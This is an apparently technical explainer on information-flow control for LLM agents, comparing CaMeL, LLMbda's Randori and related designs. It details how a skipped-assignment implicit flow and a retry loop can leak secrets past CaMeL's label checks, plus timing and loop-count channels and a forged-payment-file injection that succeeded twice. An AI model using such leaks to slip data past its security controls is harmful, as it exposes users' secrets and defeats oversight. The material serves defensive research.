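Suppose an agent manages a customer's bank account, and its plan is to email an outsider if the balance is above a threshold. Even if the email doesn't mention the balance, its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. This is an implicit flow, in which information leaks through the choice of which instructions run, without any instruction copying the secret. CaMeL handles this simple case by using a program-counter label to record when the instructions it is running depend on a secret condition, and it blocks the email.

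Garby and colleagues' example avoids the refusal by using two variables, tmp and rich, which both start as True with a public label.

1. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets tmp to False.
2. If tmp is True, the program sets rich to False.
3. If rich is True, the program sends the email.

CaMeL raises a variable's label when it runs an assignment under a secret condition. It does nothing about an assignment that it skips.

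| After step | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tmp is False, secret | tmp is True, public |
| 2 | rich is True, public | rich is False, public |
| 3 | Email sent | No email |

When the balance is high, the program skips step 2, so rich stays True. The balance caused that skip, but no instruction touched rich, so its label stays public. When the balance is low, the program skips step 1, so tmp keeps its public label and step 2 runs under a condition that looks public. In both cases, rich holds the answer with a public label, so the check in step 3 blocks nothing.

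Fenton described the problem in 1974, and Denning rewrote it as conventional program code in 1976. Later researchers rediscovered it.

A standard fix is the no-sensitive-upgrade check, which *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* (2014) applies to web browsers. The check prevents a program from assigning to a public variable while running code that depends on a secret condition. In the bank example, it stops the program at step 1 when the balance is high, so the outsider never receives the email. But the program still finishes when the balance is low, so anyone who can see whether it finished learns the same bit.

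Checking the whole program before it runs avoids this. The rules in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) require that the effects of a conditional be no more public than its condition, whichever branch runs. Both tmp and rich would need secret labels from the start, and the checker would reject the email step whatever the balance. However, it also rejects some programs that would not have leaked anything.

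To exploit the skipped assignment, an outsider would need the plan to contain these steps, but CaMeL's planner does not read untrusted text. The gap is therefore most dangerous when something has already influenced the planner, such as the message between agents that carried an injection in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. The gap also undermines any claim that CaMeL's labels would contain a hostile planner. FIDES's designers deliberately left out this kind of tracking for secrets, so they do not claim that FIDES stops such flows.

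### A retry loop that repeats the leak

When a plan fails in CaMeL, ordinary Python code outside the label-tracking interpreter reports an error to the planner and asks for a new plan. Each new attempt depends on what went wrong in the last one, but it starts with clean labels.

If CaMeL blocks a plan only when the balance is at least a certain amount, then whether the plan is blocked reveals whether the balance reaches that amount. The next plan can test a different amount. If the balance is a whole number of dollars between 0 and 1,048,575, each well-chosen test halves the range. Ten tests leave 1,024 possible balances, and twenty leave one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. In general, identifying one of n possible values takes log₂ n tests, rounded up. A four-digit code takes 14, and a random token of 16 lowercase letters and digits takes 83. A later plan could then contain the secret as an ordinary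 constant with no secret label.

Garby and colleagues object that CaMeL's loop puts no principled limit on how often the bit can be obtained. They accept a single bit, since most information-flow systems, including their own language, LLMbda, tolerate at least one per run. A system that enforces its policy by stopping programs can hardly hide that it has stopped one, and guaranteeing that a program will finish for every possible value of a secret is difficult. One bit reveals little about most secrets, since it still leaves half a million of the million possible balances, but it fully reveals a yes-or-no fact such as the result of a medical test.

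A single run can also reveal more than one bit if the agent acts before the block. If it sends a harmless message before each of ten checks, the last message shows which check stopped it, if any. That gives 11 possible outcomes, or about 3.5 bits.

A plan may leak information even when it doesn't fail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists timing, loop counts and error behaviour as signals that CaMeL does not inherently block. For example, if a plan fetches a web page n times, where n is a secret number, the page's owner can learn n by counting the requests in the access log.

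The design has a clear weakness, but the LLMbda paper does not measure how quickly either leak would work against a live CaMeL agent, so the practical severity is unclear. The retry leak needs a planner that produces useful queries, and a deployed agent may allow only a few attempts.

### Noninterference and its weaker form

Noninterference is the usual formal statement that a program keeps its secrets. Take two inputs that differ only in their secrets. If the program is noninterfering, an observer who sees only public data cannot tell the two results apart. Writing x ~ y for "the observer cannot distinguish x from y", a program P must satisfy

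if x ~ y, then P(x) ~ P(y).

The same definition covers prompt injection if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". Changing the attacker's text must then not change any trusted result.

The termination-insensitive form applies only when both runs finish. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) states that terminating programs in its own language do not leak secret data into public values. A program may still finish for one secret but stop early for another.

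A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a definition for agents has to compare the probabilities of results, including the probability of no result. In this invented example, a program replies A, replies B, or stops.

| Secret balance | Reply A | Reply B | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| High, program 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| High, program 2 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

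For a low balance, both programs behave as in the top row. Strict probabilistic noninterference would reject both, because a high balance changes the percentages. Garby and colleagues use a weaker property called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. If μ(q) and ν(q) are the probabilities of each visible result q for the two secrets, TIPNI requires

Σ max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1, summed over the visible results.

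Program 1 passes because 60% and 40% add up to 100%. If its stopped runs had finished, they could have made up the missing 10 points for each reply, so stopping can explain the whole difference. Program 2 fails because the larger values, 60% and 50%, add up to 110%. It gives reply B more often when the balance is high, and stopped runs cannot explain that.

Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish. That definition was wrong because it would have rejected program 1, whose finished runs split 62.5% to 37.5%.

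TIPNI also limits the size of the leak. The statistical distance between the two sets of results is at most the average of the two probabilities of stopping, which is 10% for program 1. If a program satisfies TIPNI and always finishes, this bound is zero, so the program also meets the strict standard.

### How far LLMbda's proof reaches

The theorem states that every LLMbda program satisfies TIPNI, including programs that prompt a model to write code and then run it. It makes no assumption about what the model's replies contain. The corresponding theorem for FIDES covers only one planning loop.

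The proof compares a program with an artificial version that replaces any computation with an empty value as soon as a label shows that the computation depends on a secret. The artificial version never uses the secret, so it produces the same results for both inputs. It also reaches each visible result at least as often as the real program, because skipping a computation removes a chance to stop. The artificial version therefore gives the single set of probabilities that TIPNI requires, which is at least as large as the real program's for both inputs and adds up to no more than 1.

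A policy violation in LLMbda leaves the program stuck, and the theorem treats this as a run that did not finish. The guarantee therefore does not cover the bit revealed by a blocked action. It does not cover timing either, because the formal model describes the final conversation and result but not how long they took. For example, the theorem would not rule out a leak through a provider's prompt cache. The theorem also treats every tool and data source as part of the program, whereas a real agent acts on outside systems while it runs. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks in front of sensitive actions.

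A proof about a design can be correct while the software contains a mistake. Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs written in it. Their theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the model, and a further proof shows that its results have the probabilities that the formal rules assign to them. CaMeL has no separate formal rules to check against, since its Python code is the only full statement of how labels spread. A proof of this kind would have exposed the skipped assignment. However, Garby and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the code that sends requests to the model, and it assumes that the model draws its replies from fixed probabilities given the conversation.

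### Two successful attacks beside a valid proof

Randori, the agent built in LLMbda, was tested on 16 banking tasks with nine attacks per task. Each task and attack pair was run three times on each of three models. Only two of the 1,296 runs ended in a successful attack, both with GPT-5.2 and the same file of forged payment instructions.

Neither success contradicts the theorem, because the planner had endorsed the file's contents and the proof does not cover the trustworthiness of data that a program has relabelled as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets. That protection held but did not help the user, because paying the wrong person does not reveal a secret.

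The two successes are also a larger share of the runs in which an attack could plausibly work than of all runs. The attack could succeed through actions that the plan might contain in only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack. These accounted for 423 runs, of which about 0.5% succeeded. Repeated runs of one combination resemble each other, and Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect score on all 47 would show only that the resistance rate is at least 92.4%.

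They say the attack fails without endorsement, and the label rules imply this. Their measurements add little evidence, because they tested Randori without endorsement only on the two models that had resisted every attack anyway. Removing endorsement cut completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 on one model and from 31 to 26 out of 48 on the other.

The benchmark would probably miss the retry leak. It scores whether a planted instruction reached its goal within one task, so piecing together a secret from many blocked runs would not count as a success.

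### The reply from the multi-agent version of CaMeL

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill and colleagues considered how both leaks affect their multi-agent system. The system does not rerun failed plans, so it avoids the retry leak. But it extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the skipped-assignment leak.

The inherited gap affects the rule their system depends on, which forbids a parent agent from putting anything derived from a tool's output into its instructions to another agent. If a variable's value depends on untrusted text but is still labelled "trusted", the interpreter may let it through. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their current software may fail to enforce the rule in such cases. They rightly argue that the design remains sound if the interpreter tracks labels correctly, but users of the current software are still exposed. No attack succeeded in their test, but the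 attacks came from AgentDojo, which is older than CaMeL and was not designed to test for this gap.

Even with a perfect interpreter, the system would not satisfy TIPNI, because untrusted data may still choose between branches that the plan already contains, such as sending an agent one of two prepared questions. Its design allows this, which is called branch steering, because it cannot add a new action to the plan. TIPNI forbids it if the choice changes a trusted result. An attacker who can only choose between two harmless questions gains very little, but branch steering matters more when a plan has a branch for every tool.

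Retries can also reappear inside a plan. In one example from the paper, the planner wrote a program that checked whether another agent's answer began with an error marker and, if so, called that agent again with a simpler question. This is safer than CaMeL's outer loop because the plan fixes the number of extra calls in advance, and because the interpreter runs the retry itself and can therefore label it. Those labels are reliable only if the interpreter handles skipped assignments correctly.

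### Limits, tracked loops and uniform errors

The simplest remedy is to limit retries, and its effect depends on whether the planner can distinguish a policy block from other errors. Suppose a request allows five attempts and ends with the first plan that finishes. If the planner can make this distinction, each failed attempt has two possible results, and the request can end in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways. If all failures look the same, there are only six outcomes, which are success on one of the five attempts or failure on all of them. The table shows the fewest requests that could identify one of 1,048,576 values, assuming that nothing else leaks.

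| Arrangement | Outcomes per request | Fewest requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited retries | No limit | 1 |
| Five attempts, distinguishable errors | 63 | 4 |
| Five attempts, uniform errors | 6 | 8 |
| One attempt, uniform errors | 2 | 20 |

These limits slow an attacker who can keep making requests but do not stop the leak. They protect better against an outsider whose text the agent reads only when its user happens to ask about it.

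Uniform error messages make a faulty plan harder to repair, because the planner learns only that something failed and has to guess what to change. CaMeL already censors error messages before the planner reads them, but Garby and colleagues say this provides no formal guarantee. Uniform wording also doesn't hide the delay, since a plan that fails at its first step usually returns sooner than one that fails at its last.

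Tracking the loop itself addresses the cause. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* points out that whether one pass through a loop finishes can decide whether another begins, so the loop's label has to reflect both. If CaMeL followed this rule, an attempt after a secret-dependent block would start with a secret label. The policy would then stop that attempt from emailing outsiders, so it could not send out what the block had revealed. But after one such block, the agent could take no public action for the rest of the request, even if its next plan was harmless.

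In Randori, a failed attempt on real data would taint every later plan, so the planner writes and corrects its program against simulated tools, whose answers contain no real data, and then runs the finished program once on the real account. A block that depends on a secret can therefore leak its one bit only once per request. The single run also prevents accidents such as paying a bill twice because the first plan failed after the payment. However, the simulation does not reveal policy violations, so a plan that breaks a policy fails in the live run and cannot be retried. Randori still completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off.

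Loops inside a plan need their own limits because the number of repetitions can reveal confidential data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends capping that number when it depends on such data, combining repeated calls into one, or switching to a strict mode that blocks state-changing actions or asks the user. With a cap of ten, an observer could still distinguish up to 11 counts, from zero to ten. Strict mode might not stop the paper's example, because fetching a page normally changes no state. To stop it, an operator would have to apply strict mode to every outgoing request. Combining the calls works only if the combined request looks the same whatever the secret number is.

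For an agent that handles valuable secrets, practice followed by a single live run leaks the least of the arrangements that still allow repairs. An operator could also watch for unusually frequent policy blocks, but with CaMeL this would produce many false alarms. CaMeL's completion rate on ordinary banking tasks fell by almost half when the checks were on, so blocks are common even when nobody is attacking.
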